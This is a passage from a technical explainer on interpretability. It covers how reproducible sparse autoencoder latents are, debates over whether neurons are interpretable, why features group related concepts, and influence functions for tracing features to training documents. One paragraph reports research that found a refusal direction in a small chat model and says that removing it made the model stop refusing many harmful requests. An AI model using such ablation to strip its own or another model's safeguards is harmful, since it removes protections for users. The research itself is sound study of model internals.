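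These dictionaries all learned from the same documents, so even a complete list of those documents would not explain why one run produced a latent for country names and another did not. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the loss, which has many local minima (settings that no small adjustment can improve). The starting weights determine which minimum training reaches.

Agreement across seeds also depends on the type of dictionary. Most of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were TopK, which keep only the $k$ strongest latents at each token instead of penalizing activation. ReLU dictionaries, which use the loss given earlier, agreed more across seeds. *Position* argues that TopK dictionaries can also be fairly consistent if they are designed and trained well, and reports a score of about 0.80 on a language model's activations, where 1 is perfect agreement. That score averages the similarity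 over all matched pairs, so it isn't comparable with the 42% of latents that passed a threshold.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each latent is to reappear when the dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in no more than 5%. With ten times as much training text, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

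Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU, which makes latent 11467 more likely to reappear if the dictionary were trained again. However, the release has only one dictionary per layer, so it can't show whether this latent would reappear.

### When the latents change but the information stays

A latent may capture something real even if it doesn't reappear when the dictionary is trained again. For example, one dictionary might have latents for "sudden eye symptoms" and "long-standing eye symptoms", while another has latents for "floaters" and "loss of vision". Both pairs might reconstruct the same activation vectors even though none of the latents match.

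Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions that one dictionary's unstable latents covered together also accounted well for the unstable latents of the other dictionaries. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Retrained dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent from the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. There are many ways to divide up a plane, and different runs divided it differently.

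This is a good reply to the claim that unstable latents are meaningless, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is meaningful. The region that GPT-2's unstable latents cover takes up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region does little to narrow down which latents a new run will produce. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be other causes. If a "floaters" latent is unstable, the question of which documents shaped that exact latent may have no useful answer, and it would make more sense to ask which documents shaped everything the model represents in that region.

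Unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed predictions much more. The labels of unstable latents were more often about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

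### Less text, or different text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of text. They trained dictionaries on activation vectors from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For Gemma 2 2B, they found these shares:

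| Training tokens | ReLU dictionary | BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. The shares should not be judged against 100%, since even dictionaries trained on identical text disagree about many latents. But the shares were still rising at 50 million tokens, when the smaller dictionaries already reconstructed the model's activity about as well as the reference did. A dictionary can therefore do well on reconstruction, the usual test of quality, long before its individual latents stabilize.

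In one example, a latent in a ReLU dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to words about medical topics, particularly cancer, diseases and research. Its counterpart in the reference dictionary, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, responded to mathematical expressions and code. Matching on encoder weights and matching on decoder weights had both produced this pair, so agreement between the two is not enough to establish a match unless the similarity is also high.

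Ghosh and colleagues also changed which activation vectors the dictionary learned from. They compared a random sample with one chosen for variety, in which each new vector had to lie far from those already selected. The varied samples contained longer vectors (19 to 29% longer on average for Gemma 2 2B). Dictionaries trained on them got better label scores in 79% of comparisons but were worse at reconstructing the activation vectors.

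With more text, the dictionaries would eventually converge only under strict conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the full-data dictionary as the total amount of data grows, provided that the loss has a single best solution (ignoring how the latents are numbered) and that training finds it. The local minima that Paulo and Belrose describe suggest that training often fails to find the best solution.

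Training on different text can change a dictionary more than changing the seed. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, two TopK dictionaries with 12,288 latents, trained on the same text with different seeds, matched on about 55% of latents. The share fell to 29% when one dictionary was trained on the Pile and the other on RedPajama, both broad collections, and to 6% when the two were trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These figures come from nearest-neighbour matching on one layer of one small model, so their order is more informative than the exact percentages.

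In the same layer, with OpenWebText as the training text, about 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in one four times as large, but only about 26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller one. This gap was almost inevitable because the smaller dictionary has only a quarter as many latents. Enlarging a dictionary mostly kept the old latents and added new ones, some of which were probably narrower versions of the old ones.

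### Concepts that get no latent

A latent for a rare concept does little to reduce a dictionary's average loss. In the toy example from the beginning, a dedicated eye-symptom latent cut the loss at the token "floaters" by 0.75. If such tokens make up one in 50 of the dictionary's training tokens, the latent lowers the average loss per token by 0.015. If they make up one in 100,000, the reduction is 0.0000075, which is 2,000 times smaller, and almost any other use of the latent would lower the loss more. The model's own knowledge of floaters is the same in both cases.

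*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines a direction that controls whether a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, refuses harmful requests. The researchers found the direction by averaging the model's activation vectors at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They then trained two dictionaries on the model with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One was trained on the Pile, which contains few harmful instructions, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

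It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's main latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile dictionary's top three latents responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. When the researchers removed the best-aligned chat latent's direction from the model's activity, the model stopped refusing many harmful requests, and this worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. So the model had a refusal mechanism that someone who looked only at the Pile dictionary could easily have missed.

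The dictionary's training text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with text from the Pile. The researchers trained only one dictionary for each combination, so they couldn't measure how much the results would change with a new seed. The choice of text may also matter less in other settings. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that existing dictionaries for Gemma reconstructed the refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chat text.

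A larger dictionary helps, but it may need to be very large. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million latents.

A dictionary trained mostly on code and novels could similarly have no latent for floaters, even if the model can explain when floaters are an emergency. A researcher could use the refusal study's method to check this. They would average the model's activation vectors over sentences about floaters, subtract the average over similar sentences about another topic, such as earache, and measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the difference. If the reconstruction is poor, training another dictionary with more medical text might produce the missing latent. Those medical documents would then have a dictionary-origin link to the latent, even though the model learned nothing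 from them.

### What it means if a latent is stable

If an eye-symptom latent returns under nearly every seed, its direction is probably not an accident of the dictionary's starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also have evidence that stability reflects what the model has learned. When they repeated their procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Many latents still had labels that scored well, so the drop in stability revealed the lack of learning better than the label scores did.

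Stability across seeds doesn't rule out an effect of the dictionary's training text, because all the dictionaries were trained on the same text. If "floaters" and "vision loss" always appear together in that text, every seed may produce the same latent combining the two. To exclude this, a researcher has to change the text as well as the seed. A latent that appears after both changes is good evidence of a pattern in the model's activity, but showing that the model uses the pattern still requires an intervention, such as suppressing the latent. Retraining a dictionary also can't identify the documents the model learned the pattern from, since the model itself doesn't change.

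### Studying neurons instead

Researchers can avoid the dictionary by studying the model's own neurons. A neuron's activation is part of the model's normal calculation, so there is no second network, second seed or dictionary-origin link. Researchers moved away from neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several groups argued in 2026 that this move was premature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder latents can.

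*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Another model could use a written description of a neuron to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen without further training generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

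Interpreting neurons still depends on a reference corpus, because a different set of passages may suggest a different meaning for the same neuron, as happened with BERT's neuron 221. A description based on what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic description doesn't mention John, although the neuron promotes that name in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

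## Why one feature responds to a family of related concepts

Suppose an eye-symptom latent reappears with new seeds and new text, so it probably reflects something in the model. Researchers have several explanations for why it responds to floaters, flashes and lost side vision. Related words appear in the same documents and help predict the same next words. Training on one phrase also changes a unit's response to similar phrases. And a model or dictionary with limited capacity may have to use one unit for several things. More than one explanation can apply to the same feature, but they lead to different predictions about what else it should respond to.

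### Words that keep the same company

Take an invented collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 2,000 mention floaters, 5,000 mention vision loss and 800 mention both. If the two subjects were unrelated, the expected number mentioning both would be

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

The actual overlap is 80 times larger. Among documents that mention floaters, 40% also mention vision loss, compared with 0.5% of the whole collection.

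A model makes better predictions if it learns which concepts tend to appear in the same documents. Suppose 40% of documents that mention floaters also mention vision loss, and a model has to assign a probability that vision loss will come up in each one. Its average loss, measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, is about 3.06 bits if it always assigns 0.5% and 0.97 bits if it assigns 40%. Language models predict tokens rather than subjects, but learning these associations lowers their loss in the same way.

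This gives the model a reason to connect floaters with vision loss, but it could do that by keeping a separate feature for each and learning a connection between them. A shared feature is useful when several expressions predict the same words. Suppose six ways of describing retinal trouble all make the same 50 words more likely, such as "ophthalmologist" and "urgent". With a feature for each expression, the model has to learn 6 × 50 = 300 connections. With one shared feature, it needs six connections in and 50 out, or 56. Documents that use any of the six expressions also train the same 50 outgoing connections, so the model can learn what follows a rare expression from documents that use the common ones.

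The mathematics is clearest for word embeddings, where each word has a single vector regardless of context. Word2vec, a method from 2013, raises the dot product between the vectors of words that appear near each other and lowers it for random pairs. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that with enough dimensions and $k$ random pairs for every real one, the best solution is

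$$v_a \cdot c_b = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} - \ln k$$

Here $v_a$ is the vector for word $a$, and $c_b$ is a second vector for word $b$, used when $b$ is the neighbour. The fraction is the same kind of ratio as the 80 above. Two words with the same ratios to every possible neighbour can therefore have the same vector, even if they never appear together. For example, a patient's "curtain over my eye" and a surgeon's "detachment" might rarely appear on the same page but still have vectors that are close together.

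With too few dimensions, the vectors can only approximate these values. Suppose, for illustration, that the value is 5 for each of two words paired with itself and 4 for the two words paired with each other. The table of values splits into two patterns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = 9\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

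The pattern with weight 9 treats the words as identical, and the one with weight 1 distinguishes them. If there is room for only one pattern, the first is the best choice, but it makes every entry 4.5 and loses the distinction. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found that a simplified word2vec learns such patterns one after another, strongest first. If a language model did the same, it would represent "eye symptom" before it distinguished floaters from vision loss. Researchers can look for this order in training checkpoints.

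More recent theory uses word statistics to derive the shapes that vectors for related words form. In language models, for example, the vectors for the months form a circle. *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a circle forms in word embeddings because how often two months appear together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, in this case the time of year, that affects the statistics of many words at once.

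If eye symptoms behave similarly, deleting the 800 documents that mention both floaters and vision loss might not split the feature, because each symptom would still appear with "retina" and "ophthalmologist" in other documents. But eye disease is much less regular than the calendar, and a large model's features depend on context in ways that a single word vector can't.

### How training on one phrase changes the response to another

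Sharing can also arise from the way training adjusts weights. Consider a unit whose response to an input $x$ is $r(x) = w \cdot x$. When the model trains on an input $a$ with loss $\ell$, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \ell'\, a$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\ell'$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the response to $a$ rises. The response to a different input $b$ then changes by

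$$\Delta r(b) = \Delta w \cdot b = -\eta\, \ell'\,(a \cdot b)$$

Training on an input $a$ changes the response to another input $b$ in proportion to $a \cdot b$. If the two inputs overlap, the response to $b$ changes even though the model has not seen $b$.

Let "floaters in my left eye" be $a = (2, 1, 0)$, "no side vision in my left eye" be $b = (2, 0, 1)$, and "simmer the sauce" be $c = (0, 0, 3)$. The weights start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and a stronger response to $a$ would lower the loss, with $\ell' = -1$. After one step, the weights are $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$. The response has risen by 0.5 for the floaters phrase and by 0.4 for the vision phrase, and it hasn't changed for the sauce phrase.

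Now add a review of a phone with a "retina" screen, $d = (1, -1, 0)$, to which the unit responds at 0.1. Suppose this response is unhelpful, so $\ell' = 1$. A step on the review changes the weights to $(0.1, 0.2, 0)$. The response to the review falls to −0.1, which a ReLU would turn into zero. The response to the floaters phrase stays at 0.4, while the response to the vision phrase drops to 0.2. The step has narrowed the unit to eye symptoms, but it has also widened the gap between the unit's responses to these two symptom phrases.

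In a deep network, the same approximation holds for a small step if we replace $a$ and $b$ with lists of how much every weight affects the unit's response to each input. Influence functions, which estimate whether a document made the network represent two concepts more or less similarly, use similar products.

Phrases can overlap without being related in meaning. "The eye of the storm" shares a token with "the eye doctor", so training on one may raise a feature's response to the other until further examples separate them. If such overlap built the eye-symptom feature, the feature would probably activate weakly on mentions of the eye of a storm or a needle, which co-occurrence alone gives little reason to expect.

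### An eye in prose, keyboard art and code

Some families of related concepts share almost no wording. In an October 2025 post, lead author Julius Tarng, Goel and colleagues had Claude draw smiley faces as ASCII art, which makes pictures from keyboard characters, and as SVG, which is code that lists the shapes in a picture. They removed all comments and descriptions so that no label identified the eyes or the face. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature was active on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages.

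These inputs share a role in the description of a face, and the feature's activation depended on that role. In the SVG drawing, the feature was active on an eye only after a circle had established the face. In the ASCII drawing, an underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two "@" signs were enough context. Putting the eyes before this context made the activation disappear.

The order mattered for other body parts too. In one SVG dog drawn by a person, the nose was listed before the eyes, and no nose feature was active on it. When the researchers moved the nose after the eyes, nose features became active. In another drawing of a dog, they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, and a "mouth and lips" feature was then most active on the dog's red collar. This mistake is easier to explain if the feature responds to whatever is most likely to be a mouth at that point in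 the drawing than if it had memorised a list of mouth shapes.

The researchers also suppressed a "say smile" feature in the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then drew a frown in both the SVG face and the ASCII face. This is better evidence of a shared concept than activations alone, because a dictionary could assign one feature to two kinds of input that the model uses differently.

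The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also link texts with few words in common. Between them, they fire on the name of the condition, its symptoms and other discussion of it. These appear together in medical writing, so co-occurrence could explain the family. But Lindsey and colleagues created part of the grouping themselves, by sorting related features by hand into groups with a single label before measuring the effects of suppressing them. "Preeclampsia" in their diagrams is one of these groups, so its breadth doesn't show how broad any single feature is.

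The case also shows that when one feature activates another, the two concepts can appear to share a single feature. Someone who saw only the visual-deficit features fire on a prompt about headache and high blood pressure might conclude that they also represent those symptoms, when the preeclampsia features had activated them. Likewise, an apparent eye-symptom feature that fires on "floaters" could be a vision-loss feature activated by a separate retinal-detachment feature.

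### Broad latents and narrow ones

A dictionary with few latents has to use them for broad concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million latents, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three dictionaries described the same model, so the model already distinguished concepts that the smallest dictionary merged. A latent for eye symptoms could likewise split into latents for floaters, flashes and retinal detachment.

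Splitting can leave the broader latent inactive on some examples of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined latents for the first letter of a word. One seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction included the first-letter information. The paper calls this "feature absorption".

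The dictionary's loss encourages a single latent to represent both a general concept and a specific case of it. Suppose a model represents any eye trouble with the vector $(1, 0)$ and adds $(0, 1)$ if the trouble is a detached retina, so a detached retina is $(1, 1)$. If a dictionary learns these two directions separately, both latents have an activation of 1 on "detached retina", for a total of 2. If the second latent instead has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, it can reconstruct the whole vector alone with an activation of 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the vector equally well, but the second reduces the sparsity penalty from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. The general latent can then have encoder weights of $(1, -1)$, which give 1 for other eye trouble and 0 for a detached retina.

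The model's own vector for a detached retina still includes the general eye-trouble direction, so this gap comes from the dictionary.

A model can also have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, describes training versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responded to many kinds of car. In larger versions, separate neurons responded to more specific kinds. Although the small networks were short of neurons, they still grouped cars with other cars.

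### Superposition and neurons with unrelated jobs

Other units seem to group things at random. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this account, a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as its own direction, and these directions overlap, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

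Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, such as $(1, 0)$ for floaters, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for recipes and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for football. The network can read off each concept by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with that concept's direction and applying ReLU. When only floaters are present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The network can therefore tell the three concepts apart when one is present at a time, even though the second neuron responds to both recipes and football (with opposite signs).

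If floaters and recipes occur together, the combined vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and each concept reads as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When each feature was rarely active, they found arrangements like this one, including five features spaced as a pentagon in two dimensions.

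Floaters and vision loss appear together 80 times more often than chance in the invented collection, which makes them poor candidates for superposition, so a feature that covers both is hardly evidence of it. A neuron that responded equally to floaters and to simmering sauce would be better evidence, but not proof.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if eye symptoms have the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and recipes have $(0.8, -0.6)$, both neurons respond to both concepts. This isn't superposition, because two neurons have room for two concepts and the directions don't interfere.

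### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, who helped find the evidence for superposition in image models, now argues that researchers misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this form. He now thinks that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape they share.

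He attributes much of the remaining mess in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were originally easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and the model's size and training data unchanged, he found that 99 to 100% were.

Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one thing, then to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If we saw the neuron only after training, "iy" and "do it yourself" might look like an arbitrary pair.

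The mechanisms above could produce both steps. "Diy" contains the letters of "iy", so training on one could raise the response to the other. "Do it yourself" shares few letters with "diy", but it appears in the same places and predicts the same words. An eye-symptom neuron might similarly come to respond to "retina", then to "detached retina", and then to "a curtain coming down over my left eye". Without the intermediate step, a single top-activating example from each end might not reveal the connection.

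In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's labelling project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

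These figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have improved. Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron that responded positively to floaters and negatively to recipes would count as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean that both were clean in only 81% of neurons.

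The number of subjects a neuron seems to respond to also depends on how far down the list of activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic activates more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and readers could disagree about whether these are the same subject. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying heavily on a single score and cares more about why things share a neuron, which is also the more useful question for tracing a feature to documents.

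### Objections and further tests

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the reactions to the essay that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of how the best models work is understood by anyone, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

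Two sets of tests in November weakened Potts's objection. Hilton's is harder to address with a survey of neurons, because someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

In the companion paper to the essay, Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them, rather than by whether the texts looked alike. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Some were polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare group of activations for tornadoes, which might reflect the state's weather or just the shared letters "ado".

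Research agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of a description, since the agents had to produce new members of the family instead of recognising old ones. But the descriptions were best for strong activations and less informative about weak ones, which would probably include responses to the related concepts a neuron expands to cover.

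Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation, so it can respond to unrelated texts when the same contribution is useful in all of them. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

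This weakens the case for arbitrary packing, but the 1% isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap counted cases where a neuron contributed two concepts at once, while Cammarata counted the roles a pole plays across many texts. Shone and Dunlap's results also suggest that a family can be based on the output, which may be true of the Gemma 2 9B latent for eye symptoms that promotes "consult" and "doctor".

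They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So the knowledge that floaters can precede a detached retina is probably spread across many neurons, and an eye-symptom neuron would be only one of them.

The tests of neuron sparsity may not extend to other models. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they tested in one model, which increased loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families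 of ordinary models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had one clear job, an explanation of a single token would still be enormous. This supports Hilton's point more than it refutes Cammarata's, since a model can use more neurons per token without any of them having unrelated jobs. The post does not test the 90% figure but describes a planned labelling study that would.

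Some models, including the one Goodfire tested, divide their neurons among many small "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. In two models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because each expert saw only tokens that were already similar. An eye-symptom neuron might look specific to eyes merely because its expert receives little except medical text. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

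### Telling the explanations apart

For the eye-symptom feature, each explanation leads to a different expectation about the passages at its edges.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared contexts | Activations on terms that rarely appear together but precede the same words | Compare patients' phrases with surgeons' terms |
| Overlapping inputs | Weak activations on "eye of the storm" or "retina display" | Replace the shared words with synonyms |
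| A small dictionary | Separate latents for floaters and vision loss in a larger dictionary | Train one on the same activations |
| Absorption | Silence exactly where a narrower latent is active | Compare the directions of the two latents |
| Superposition | Activations on unrelated subjects that rarely occur with eye symptoms | See whether later neurons use them differently |
| A chain of features | Activations on text that only implies eye trouble | Suppress the suspected earlier feature |
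| A shared output | Activations on other symptoms that call for a doctor | Measure which tokens the feature promotes |

Two short phrases can test whether a feature groups concepts by shared contexts or by shared wording. "Cobwebs drifting across everything I look at" describes eye floaters without any of the usual words, and "floaters for the swimming pool" uses the word for something else. A feature that fires on the first phrase but not the second responds to the meaning. The opposite result would suggest a feature for the word "floaters". If the feature fires strongly on the first and weakly on the second, it may have begun by responding to the word and later expanded to the symptom, as the "iy" neuron expanded to cover "do it yourself". Training checkpoints could show whether the response to the word came first.

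If the larger dictionary has separate latents for floaters and vision loss, the model must distinguish them somehow, but it may also have a direction they share. A researcher could check by comparing the directions of the two new latents. A cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, would indicate a large common component, and a similarity near zero would suggest that the smaller dictionary had merged two separate concepts.

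Retraining the model without the 800 documents that mention both symptoms would help show whether they were necessary, which tests on the finished model can't settle. The family should weaken if it depends on direct co-occurrence, but if it depends on shared contexts, most of it should survive, as the circle of months did.

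## Estimating which documents shaped a feature with influence functions

Retraining a model without each of several million documents in turn is impractical, so an influence function estimates the outcome from the existing model. Influence functions are a form of training data attribution, a group of methods that estimate how much individual training examples contributed to something a model does or contains. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and credits Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang with adapting it to neural networks in 2017.

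### Deriving the formula

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, meaning all its weights in one long list. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the model's next-token loss on document $z$. Training on $n$ documents searches for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss. If document $z$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta)\right]$$

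The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. At a minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Suppose the extra weight has moved the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. The first term was zero before the move and is now about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes. In other words, it measures how sharply the loss curves. The second term is about $\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z)$, with the gradient taken at the original parameters. So $H\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0$, which gives

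$$\Delta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Finally, let $m$ be a number that measures the feature, and let $\nabla m$ list how fast it rises as each parameter increases. The move changes $m$ by about $\nabla m \cdot \Delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of the document:

$$I(z) = -\nabla m \cdot H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A positive influence means that extra weight on the document would raise $m$. Removing the document amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts a change in $m$ of $-I(z)/n$. Some papers drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of a positive score.

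Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss curves four times as sharply along the first as along the second, with $H = \mathrm{diag}(2,\ 0.5)$. Let $m$ be the activation of the eye-symptom feature on "floaters in my left eye", with $\nabla m = (1, 1)$. A leaflet on retinal detachment has the gradient $(-0.4, -0.1)$, and a forum thread about floaters has $(-0.1, -0.4)$.

Without $H$, the two documents tie, because $-\nabla m \cdot \nabla L(z)$ is 0.5 for both. This is the product from the earlier account of how a training step on one phrase changes the response to another. With $H$, the first entry of each gradient is divided by 2 and the second by 0.5:

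$$I(\text{leaflet}) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 \qquad I(\text{thread}) = 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85$$

The thread has more than twice the influence because it mostly pushes on the second parameter. The average loss is flatter there, so the other documents do less to push the parameter back. With 1,000 training documents, removing the thread would lower the activation by about 0.00085.

### Choosing what to measure

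The formula needs a quantity $m$ that changes smoothly with the parameters, and there are at least two choices for a feature. The simplest is the feature's activation on a chosen piece of text, as in the example. This should be the value before the ReLU threshold, because if the feature is inactive on that text, a small change to the parameters leaves the value after the ReLU at zero. Then $\nabla m$ is zero and every document gets an influence of zero.

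The other option is to measure the angle between two directions, which suits the question of why floaters and vision loss share a feature. A researcher could find a direction for each symptom by subtracting average activation vectors, as in the refusal study, and use the cosine similarity of the two directions as $m$. For example, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a similarity of 0.6, and a document that moved the first to $(0.7, 0.7)$ would raise it to 0.71. Documents with a large positive influence on $m$ are candidates for having moved the two symptoms' directions closer together.

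The score estimates a model-origin link if $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L$ is its next-token loss, and a dictionary-origin link if $\theta$ is the dictionary's weights and $L$ is the dictionary's loss. The formula also gives a score for text that was in neither training set, which estimates what adding the text to the training data would do.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers replace it with something smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three replacements.

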